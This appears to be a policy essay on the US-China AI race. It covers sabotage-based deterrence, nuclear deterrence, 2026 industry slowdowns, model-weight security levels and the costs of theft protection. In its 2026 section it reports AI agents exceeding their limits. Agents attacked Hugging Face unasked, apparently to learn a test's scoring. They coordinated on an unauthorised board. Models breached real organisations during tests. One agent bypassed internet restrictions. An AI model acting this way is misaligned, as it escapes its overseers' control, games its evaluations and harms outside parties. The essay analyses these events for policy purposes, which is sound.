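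Katzke and Futerman count the prospect of an attack as a danger, but it might also keep the peace, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes relying on it to do so. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that any state's bid for superintelligence threatens all the others. If the state loses control of its system, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, by secretly spoiling the AI's training or, in the extreme case, bombing data centres. Because each government knows this, none dares to try. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claims that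 it already describes the situation of the leading AI powers.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues against an American Manhattan Project because satellites could easily find its compound, missiles could destroy it, and many of the top researchers it would need are Chinese citizens. It also rejects a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger one and no country could check that the others had stopped.

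Officials in a race might also accept too much risk. Before the first atomic test, when some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable probability at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that leaders afraid of falling behind would accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of an AI.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the requirements for deterrence by sabotage, each of which is open to doubt. States need a clear red line that they can monitor, the ability to sabotage a project that crosses it, and a credible willingness to do so. The projects also need security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the AI but weak enough for rival governments to look inside and interfere.

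AI capabilities are harder for governments to detect than missiles, because much of the progress happens in software, data and private computing clusters, and even the developers' own tests measure capabilities imprecisely. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make data centres more transparent to each other, but this would also make the models easier for spies to steal.

Choosing a red line is no easier. One suggestion is to forbid training a model with advanced hacking ability. But companies in both countries already train models that can hack, and these improve every few months. The parties would have to agree on an exact level and a test for it. Nuclear deterrence doesn't have this problem, because everyone would recognise a nuclear attack. A government that wanted to stop a superintelligence would have to act before its rival had harmed anyone, based on a guess about what the rival's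 computers would soon produce.

It would also need an attack that was effective but limited. Nobody knows whether cyberattacks would stop a well-protected project for long, or whether an attacker could repeat them after the victim had fixed the weakness. Bombing data centres would work better, but it would mean attacking a nuclear power, and states have rarely sabotaged each other on that scale outside wartime. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war over an activity that looks harmless. They allow that leaders might take the risk if a rival's AI was visibly improving itself at great speed, though that would leave very little time to act.

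There is also a historical reason for doubt. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Although the United States was far stronger than China and feared a Chinese bomb, it did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

Secret sabotage is the kind least likely to start a war. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Karl Mueller notes that many kinds of attack could remain covert, which would make it hard for the victim to threaten retaliation. But secrecy also weakens sabotage as a deterrent, because a developer that mistakes an attack for a technical fault learns nothing about what its rival will tolerate.

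Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think deterrence could still delay very advanced AI and give researchers longer to make it safe. It would work only while leaders on both sides believed that pressing ahead would bring sabotage or war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect it to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep changing what each side can build. If neither side gives up its ambitions in the meantime, deterrence may only postpone the confrontation.

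### Three ways to lose

People who want to race usually compare winning with coming second. Rendall and colleagues list three ways a race could go wrong for the United States: China could overtake it, the race could cause a war, or humans could lose control of the AI.

At most one country can win, and an American program could make China try harder. If the United States is ahead partly because China has not yet made an all-out effort, provoking that effort puts the lead at risk.

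A war could begin in several ways besides a deliberate attack on data centres. As AI speeds up military decisions, a state that fears losing its nuclear forces in a surprise attack might let a machine decide when to launch them. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. The two sides could also misjudge their relative strength. If a cyberattack has disabled some of a country's weapons without its knowledge, both countries may enter a crisis, each believing it would win. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims as its territory, is the most obvious place for such a crisis.

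The third danger is the gravest because there might be no winner. Racing leaves less time for safety research and makes the two countries less willing to work on safety together. It also gives the least careful developer more influence. If several projects could build a superintelligence but disagree about whether it is safe, the most optimistic one will go first, even if all the others are right to wait.

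Rendall and colleagues want the United States to fund safety research instead, and to share the results with China. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. A method for keeping an AI under control could be worth sharing for a similar reason, since no country gains if a rival's system escapes. But AI safety research may also make AI more useful, and a government would hesitate to share anything that helped its rival catch up.

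### China's aims

Much of the case for a crash program depends on what China is doing. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet seem bent on reaching superintelligence first. They say its public statements and actions do not suggest that goal, and they see much less secrecy and control of technology than in the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the idea of an AI race and concludes that people associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of it, some for commercial reasons.

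The behaviour of Chinese companies fits this view. Nearly all their leading models are open-weight, and the Chinese government would probably not let companies give them away if it expected one to become a decisive weapon.

Some evidence points the other way. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Public behaviour is also a poor guide to secret programs, as the Soviet biological weapons program showed. Chinese companies could release their current models while a government laboratory kept better ones secret.

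Mueller suggests that China might instead choose to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans pay for the discoveries and then copying them and using them more effectively. An American crash program would then do much of China's research for it, giving China less reason to sabotage American laboratories and more reason to spy on them.

The evidence therefore better supports the claim that China isn't racing now than the claim that it won't race later. Aschenbrenner could accept all of this evidence, since he expects China's effort to begin later. But the evidence weakens the argument for starting an American crash program now, because the program might provoke the Chinese effort it is supposed to beat.

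### Nuclear weapons and the limits of a lead

In the RAND and Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that a lead in AGI, a term he uses to include superintelligence, probably could not overcome nuclear weapons. If he is right, coming second would be much less frightening.

Fearon explains that nuclear weapons changed war because a state can now destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 2% of China's population and 7% of America's, yet its bombs make it quite safe from invasion by either. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction than a wrestling match. Each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is weaker.

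To escape this, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all of the enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Even with just 1,000 essential, independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of success, all would succeed only 37% of the time. The defender could lower the odds further with decoys.

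Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. An enemy could overwhelm missile defences with more missiles and decoys, or avoid them by smuggling a bomb into a city or hiding one on the seabed near a port. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

Aschenbrenner would reply that this underestimates what billions of automated scientists could invent. Fearon admits he would not know what to do if an AI could take over the minds of a country's leaders or officers, but he thinks policy cannot prepare for every power someone can imagine. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat may be likely even if it is hard to conceive of. They suggest that humans guessing how a superintelligence might disarm them could be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

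Fearon's argument is most convincing for a lead of months. Inventions need factories, training and organisation before they change a war, and many of the defences he lists, such as mobile launchers and keeping nuclear command systems off computer networks, already exist. His argument might be weaker for a lead of several years if AI and robots could also build and deploy new weapons very quickly. Even then, a leader would have to be almost certain that the strike would work, because a single failure could mean the loss of several cities.

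He concludes that the fear of a decisive advantage does not justify an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack. He worries more about AI that helps terrorists make biological and chemical weapons, which the United States and China share an interest in preventing.

Mueller adds that if Chinese leaders believe an American superintelligence could disarm them, they may attack even if Fearon is right that it never could. Americans who try to win support for a crash program by promising a decisive advantage could therefore cause a war over a weapon that would not have worked.

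### A case for speed without secrecy

Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection, defends fast development without relying on a decisive advantage. She argues that the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, when states know something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when states' uncertainty about each other's capabilities and intentions contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If AGI came sooner, this period would be shorter.

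Kreps also expects AGI to help governments manage crises. It could simulate how an opponent would react to a blockade or economic sanctions and warn leaders about consequences they had missed. If rival governments used similar simulations, they would be less likely to misread each other.

Her argument assumes that governments can roughly judge their rivals' progress from published test results, computing power and similar signs. She acknowledges the problem that a country that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. She also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which makes the uncertain period long. Many experts now expect it within a decade, so that period may be short whether or not governments hurry.

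Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed itself is the danger. He predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He already sees competition making companies less careful. Outside testers now often get a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do.

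The two disagree about how fast AI should advance, but both want countries to be able to observe each other's progress. Kreps's argument therefore gives little support to a new Manhattan Project. If the government moved AI research into a secret compound, China would have fewer test results and other signs to judge American progress by, and so more reason to fear the worst.

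## The American dispute of 2026 over slowing down

The second half of 2026 tested Miles Brundage's claim that competition makes AI companies less careful. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading American developers, each held back part of their work while competing with each other and with China. Anthropic did so while preparing for what became the largest initial public offering in history.

### The attack on Hugging Face

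In July OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Many of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, although nobody had asked them to. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

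OpenAI then suspended some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks) for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic had similar trouble on a smaller scale. Its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The company halted external hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

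Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared August 2026 to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake, though he noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. The companies cited the incidents as their reason for pausing. They did not have to address competition with China, because a pause of a few weeks matters little when the American lead is six to nine months.

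### Amodei's proposal and Trump's refusal

China became central to the dispute in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a longer and more general slowdown. He took up the phrase "pacing the frontier", the title of a letter by employees of AI companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the Hugging Face attack. It did little damage, but he thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar, more capable swarm might take over the entire internet.

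He proposed three steps:

- Each company would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with the same kind of access as employees, who would check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
- The democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

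Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Amodei argued that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He also promised that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice the American lead. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he accepted that this lead limits how far the democracies can slow down. China therefore affected how much restraint Amodei asked for but did not stop him from taking the first step.

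Amodei's competitors Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Three days before the essay, OpenAI had called the idea of "racing forward at all costs" absurd (Curi, Mills and Fried, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine the company's speed, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). But like Amodei, he stressed that pacing does not mean stopping (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).

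President Trump rejected the proposal, arguing that the United States was ahead of China and had to stay ahead. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026). Leavy (2026) sided with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, objected for the opposite reason, describing the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei had given it some grounds for suspicion by presenting the slowdown as compatible with keeping China behind.

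Trump's refusal mattered most for the second step. If competitors agree among themselves to slow down, a court may treat the agreement as a cartel. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether this would be legal. Without the government's support, companies could slow down only individually if they wanted to avoid that legal risk.

### Another pause and the White House Accord

On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had also paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models whenever the work involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says the September pause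 came "at a real competitive cost".

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". It leaves each company free to choose its own speed, so Gan's model predicts that it will not slow the race.

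Amodei later welcomed the accord because it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Trump had not changed his mind about speed, and on the day of the signing he vowed never to "stifle" AI. His argument about China had kept limits on speed out of American policy, but he still endorsed audits, which do little to reduce the United States' lead.

### A six-week delay, announced after the share sale

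Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The IPO raised $81.3 billion, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026). Eleven days later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for a federal law and described what Anthropic was already doing.

Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its makers intend. Dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were doing the same. Smaller research projects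 continued, so Anthropic would make up some of the lost time.

Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes later models more capable. The company may still use the model for safety research during that time. He wants the law to require every leading developer to wait longer, about 60 to 90 days. He called this a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

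OpenAI answered within hours with a different proposal, a flexible limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to prove that its safeguards worked at one level before moving to the next. OpenAI did not say what role governments should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Amodei rejected a complete stop partly because of China, arguing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also used the race to show how much Anthropic was giving up by pausing. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

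If every American company lost six weeks while China lost none, the delay would use up roughly 12% to 23% of an American lead of six to twelve months. But OpenAI and the other American companies did not have to join this delay, so Anthropic mostly risks falling behind them. Competition with China is a better argument against a long slowdown of the whole American industry than against a short delay by one company.

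### What the companies stood to gain and lose

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, examined the S-1, the filing in which Anthropic described itself to investors. The company had about $131 billion on hand but had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. On his reading, its main business plan was to have AI build better AI, and it expected to lose to its rivals if that plan failed. He also concluded that Anthropic would not limit the pace of frontier development on its own. It would admit evaluators, but it wanted any other measures to apply to the whole industry.

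Such commitments make a long pause expensive, because a company that has promised to pay for computing power needs new products and growing revenue. They also tie the company's market value to how fast it develops AI. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The founders presented the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks, according to Boston 25 News (*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*).

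A slowdown can also be profitable. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that each new model costs far more than the last, so investors can more easily see how a company will make money if it spends less on racing. Rules can protect established companies as well. In 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to achieve "regulatory capture", which means shaping regulation to serve one's own interests. Critics found new support in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked and one of its main lobbyists promised changes. These details come from the Chinese edition of the same UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

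It also gives a reply from the economist Alex Tabarrok, who says companies usually capture regulation slowly and behind closed doors. Politicians are debating AI in public, where voters are suspicious of the industry and companies have less control over the result. This makes Sacks's explanation less likely but does not rule it out, because the law Amodei wants would let regulators decide which companies it covers.

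The share price is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the November essay, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that funds following the MSCI stock indexes had to buy them that day. Investors had also known of the delay for a month, because the S-1, filed on 26 October, listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks.

Anthropic would lose customers and investment by slowing down alone, but it might gain if everyone slowed down together. This is the prisoner's dilemma in RAND's model, and it can explain why a company would sincerely ask for a law that binds its rivals while doing only a little on its own. Nvidia has a different interest because it sells the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes a slowdown.

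### Race language in requests to governments

Companies that warn about racing have often cited the race when asking for favourable policies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a House committee in 2025 that without strong export controls, the largest AI data centres might move abroad, as solar panel manufacturing had. Clark (2025) pointed out that the American share of world chip production had fallen from 40% in 1990 to 12%. Speaking for Anthropic in the Senate later that year, Chhabra (2025) said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic urged the United States not to squander its advantage.

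Amodei kept making this case during the campaign for a slowdown. In a June 2026 essay, he imagined an alliance of democracies that used supply chains and export controls to cut itself off from autocracies. The Decoder called this "Cold War logic in AI clothing". He told CBS News in September that he had "a hawkish position on China" (Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). In a November essay, he supported three bills to restrict China's access to chips or the tools to make them.

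Chip controls would protect the American lead, but they would also handicap Chinese companies that compete with Anthropic. Opponents of regulation use the rivalry to argue for lighter rules. A chip seller can use it to argue for exports, by claiming that Chinese developers will otherwise switch to Chinese chips. Because the rivalry can support such different requests, a company's request is better evidence of its interests than of the rivalry itself.

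The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have helped drive the American policy of promoting AI at home and denying it to China. It contrasts Amodei's support for that policy with his 2017 warning that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". This account fits Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the story of a race came largely from the United States.

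But Amodei's change of mind has an innocent explanation too. Chinese companies were much further from the frontier in 2017 than now, and a person who feared the Chinese government could reasonably worry more as they caught up. There is also independent evidence for the companies' main factual claim, that China is close behind, because British and American government testers have measured a gap of months.

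The pressure exists in China as well. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, expects AI to match him at his speciality within a year. In a blog post quoted in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026), he wrote that he keeps working because other companies would build the same models if he stopped. He especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. American developers give similar reasons, although Liu is speaking about companies more than countries and does not represent his government.

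In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the rivalry is real and that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he disputes how much depends on the outcome. He asks how a small advantage in AI would become military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. If AI became strong enough to outweigh these, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. Companies with a stake in the race may therefore be wrong about how dangerous a Chinese lead would be, even if they are right that China is close behind.

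### Whether a slowdown would hand China the lead

Even if the American lead matters greatly, a slowdown would not necessarily shrink it. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers, now six to seven months behind, would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American companies. They gain from distillation, published research, stolen secrets, and methods that American companies have already proved to work. If American companies kept new models private for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of fresh material to learn from, so the true gap might stay the same or even grow.

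Keeping models private gives testers more time but does not slow research inside the companies. Limiting computing power would slow that research, but it would also shrink the American lead more. ChinaTalk still expects the United States to keep part of its lead, because each step of improvement requires several times as much computing power as the last. If each step required ten times as much, a company that gave up half its computing power would fall behind by only about 0.3 of a step.

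This is a better answer to Trump than a promise that China will slow down too, because it does not rely on Chinese goodwill. It is weaker when applied to the longer slowdowns some researchers want. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it will take many years to make superintelligence safe, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused to hold back, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

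Even Amodei's "extra year or two" is longer than the present lead. Without an agreement, he could get it only if Chinese progress slowed along with American progress, or if export controls widened the gap.

### How much the companies held back

AI companies showed restraint in 2026 despite their rivalry. OpenAI interrupted work on its best models twice, the second time in the same week that Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic delayed the most expensive stage of its next model. Amodei also wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. If the companies' accounts are accurate, this restraint set them back.

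But most of these measures lasted only weeks, and some also served the companies' own interests. Better protection for model weights reduces the danger from stolen AI but also protects Anthropic's most valuable property. An agent that escapes its restrictions could lead to lawsuits and new regulation, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to stop and repair its systems. Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule, with new models ten days after the first essay and ten days before the IPO.

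Outsiders also cannot easily check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic knew its original planned start date, and only Anthropic will decide when its security is good enough. The S-1 offers some support, because a false statement to investors could bring legal trouble. Embedded evaluators could do more, but Mowshowitz judges in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they were promised, partly to protect trade secrets. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies that cannot see each other's progress soon enough have less reason to hold back.

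The pauses are therefore good evidence that companies will stop briefly after an alarming failure, but weaker evidence that they would accept a lasting disadvantage. Anthropic's 14-day rule comes closer to showing that they would, because no accident forced Anthropic to adopt it and it applies to every new frontier model. But 14 days is short, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. Amodei has said the company will extend the pretraining delay if its security is not ready by January. According to UA.News, investors might notice the effects of an extension in the second half of 2027.

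## Protecting a lead from theft, and what the protection costs

A developer that is six months ahead has built its lead by using computing power, running experiments and trying ideas that failed. A rival that copies the results doesn't have to repeat this work, so a theft could wipe out the lead in a day, while a slowdown would use it up gradually.

### What a rival can copy

The fastest way to catch up is to copy the model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief would still need chips, but far fewer than the developer used. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds that many safeguards are part of the weights, so a thief could remove them and pass on unrestricted copies.

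By December 2025 there was no confirmed, public case of anyone stealing a model's weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). That is only mildly reassuring, because a successful spy has every reason to keep quiet, as Klaus Fuchs did until 1950. RAND did, however, count at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its time, citing models from Meta and Mistral.

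A stolen model goes out of date, and a leader that still does faster research will pull ahead again. That may change once AI does the research itself, because whoever stole the model would also gain its ability to do research. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, expect the value of a frontier model to come increasingly from its use in research inside the company rather than from sales.

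Research ideas are harder to guard than weights. In a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain that ideas are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that some can be passed on in a brief conversation. The experts they consulted thought that attackers at every level of skill could use spies and careless talk. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that learned six months' worth of the leader's ideas could match the leader's performance with about 40% less computing power than it would otherwise need.

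Distillation does not require a break-in, because any customer can collect a model's answers and train another model on them. Thiergart and colleagues therefore count outputs among the things a developer must protect, but a company that sells answers cannot keep them secret. It can close suspicious accounts and forbid customers to train rival models, though someone gathering training data may look much like any other heavy user.

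In 2026 American companies accused Chinese developers of distilling their models on a large scale. It is unclear how much this matters for the American lead. ChinaTalk's estimate of what Chinese developers gain from American companies does not separate distillation from other ways of learning. If distillation accounts for most of the gain, withholding new models would slow Chinese developers considerably. If it accounts for little, American companies that withheld their models would lose customers and gain almost no time.

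### RAND's five security levels

RAND used interviews with about 30 experts to define five security levels (SL1 to SL5) for model weights. Each level describes the attackers a system should be able to stop and includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor login, regular software updates |
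| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Fewer people with access, constant monitoring, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | Complete isolation of stored weights, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

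The most capable states can run more than 100 SL4 operations each year, but only a handful of SL5 operations. Thiergart and colleagues compare an SL5 operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. A government that believed a rival was close to superintelligence would probably use one of its few SL5 operations to steal the rival's AI.

At SL5, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, except when the model is serving customers. Strict rules prevent even authorised staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room. The company makes its own hardware and software or buys them from extremely reliable suppliers. If a critical system fails, engineers are not allowed to plug in an outside device to find the fault.

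RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Its experts disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

### How well developers protect their models

In May 2025 *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* judged that AI projects fell far short of keeping out a determined state. For example, Anthropic's security standard at the time, ASL-3, covered attacks by criminals, corporate spies and employees, as well as broad, untargeted hacking by states, but not attacks that a state had specially designed. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard later, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

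The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found a similar picture across the industry, where some developers had committed to stopping criminal syndicates and insiders and others had made no public security commitments. In an undated talk, *Security*, the SL5 standard's lead author said that some developers still kept weights on researchers' laptops, though she expected this to become rarer.

Her group, the SL5 Task Force, published the first draft of its standard in March 2026. Government specialists and security staff from leading AI companies contribute to its work. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Companies would have to start preparing now, because secure buildings and chips take years to develop, and the AI chips on sale do not yet meet the requirements. The group is unsure whether a private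 company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help or new legal powers.

### What the protection costs

Strict security slows research. Under the draft standard, any system that uses the most sensitive weights directly must be inside an enclosed part of the network, in a single building. It can run only code that has passed tests and carries an approved signature. Large data transfers between buildings must use encrypted disks or similar media. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this could make training one model across several sites infeasible.

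Protecting ideas is even more disruptive, because it affects conversations and documents as well as computers. At the fourth level described by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, engineers give up AI coding assistants that run outside the organisation's own systems. At the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, though AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

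No one seems to have published a measurement of how much the top security levels would slow an AI company, and no AI company is known to work at them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts who favoured strong security generally accepted that it was expensive, and disagreed with the others mainly about whether it was worth it. Richard Feynman's story of the technicians at Los Alamos suggests that secrecy can slow work a great deal, but it is only an anecdote.

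The closest recent figure for how much security slows AI development is Anthropic's pretraining delay of at least six weeks, only part of which was for security. That part came from improving the defences, a delay that happens once, whereas working behind them would slow every later project too.

Vetting takes time and can drive away talented researchers, many of whom could take a job elsewhere. For the most sensitive jobs, the draft standard requires interviews with applicants and their referees, intensive monitoring, and restrictions that continue after an employee leaves. The upper levels of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' framework add limits on travel and remote work, a duty to report relationships and, at the highest level, living quarters on site.

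Foreign staff make a lead especially hard to protect. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that many employees of AI companies have strong ties abroad. A company that dismissed these employees would lose much of its expertise and could cause the leak it feared, since they would take what they knew to their next employer.

Tight security also reduces outside scrutiny. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. A company under that limit would hesitate to give outside evaluators access, even though they are best placed to notice that its safety work is failing.

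### When protection pays for itself

A simple sum shows how these costs compare with the danger of theft. The numbers are illustrative and do not estimate any real project.

Suppose a project would finish in 24 months and its rival in 30, a lead of 6 months. If perfect protection against theft adds 10% to the project's schedule, the project takes 26.4 months and its lead shrinks to 3.6 months. Without protection, a theft that erases the whole lead happens with probability p, so the average lead is 6(1 − p) months. Protection therefore gives the longer average lead when p is above 40%.

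More generally, the threshold is the months that protection costs divided by the months of lead. It changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Protection pays if the chance of theft is above |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Protection adds only 5% to the schedule | 20% |
| Protection adds 25% | Never, because it uses up the whole lead |
| The project has only 12 months to run | 20% |
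| A theft erases only half the lead | 80% |
| Protection still leaves a 20% chance of theft | 52% |
| The rival protects itself too and also slows by 10% | 0%, because the lead grows to 6.6 months |

The fourth row supports the SL5 Task Force's plan to prepare early but impose the strictest rules late. A 10% slowdown over the last six months loses only 0.6 months, but a spy could have taken the important ideas before then. The case in the last row is unlikely to help the United States much against the Chinese developers that publish their weights, since those developers have little reason to pay to protect them.

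Comparing average leads can also be misleading. If the leader needs at least three months for safety work, a protected lead of 3.6 months guarantees that time, while an unprotected project has it only if no theft occurs. Protection is then worthwhile however small the chance of theft. But if the leader needs the six-month delay that Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes, the protected lead is always too short, and the leader can get enough time only by going without protection and avoiding theft.

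### The shutdown of June 2026

Some of these costs appeared on the evening of 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered even those inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). This was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

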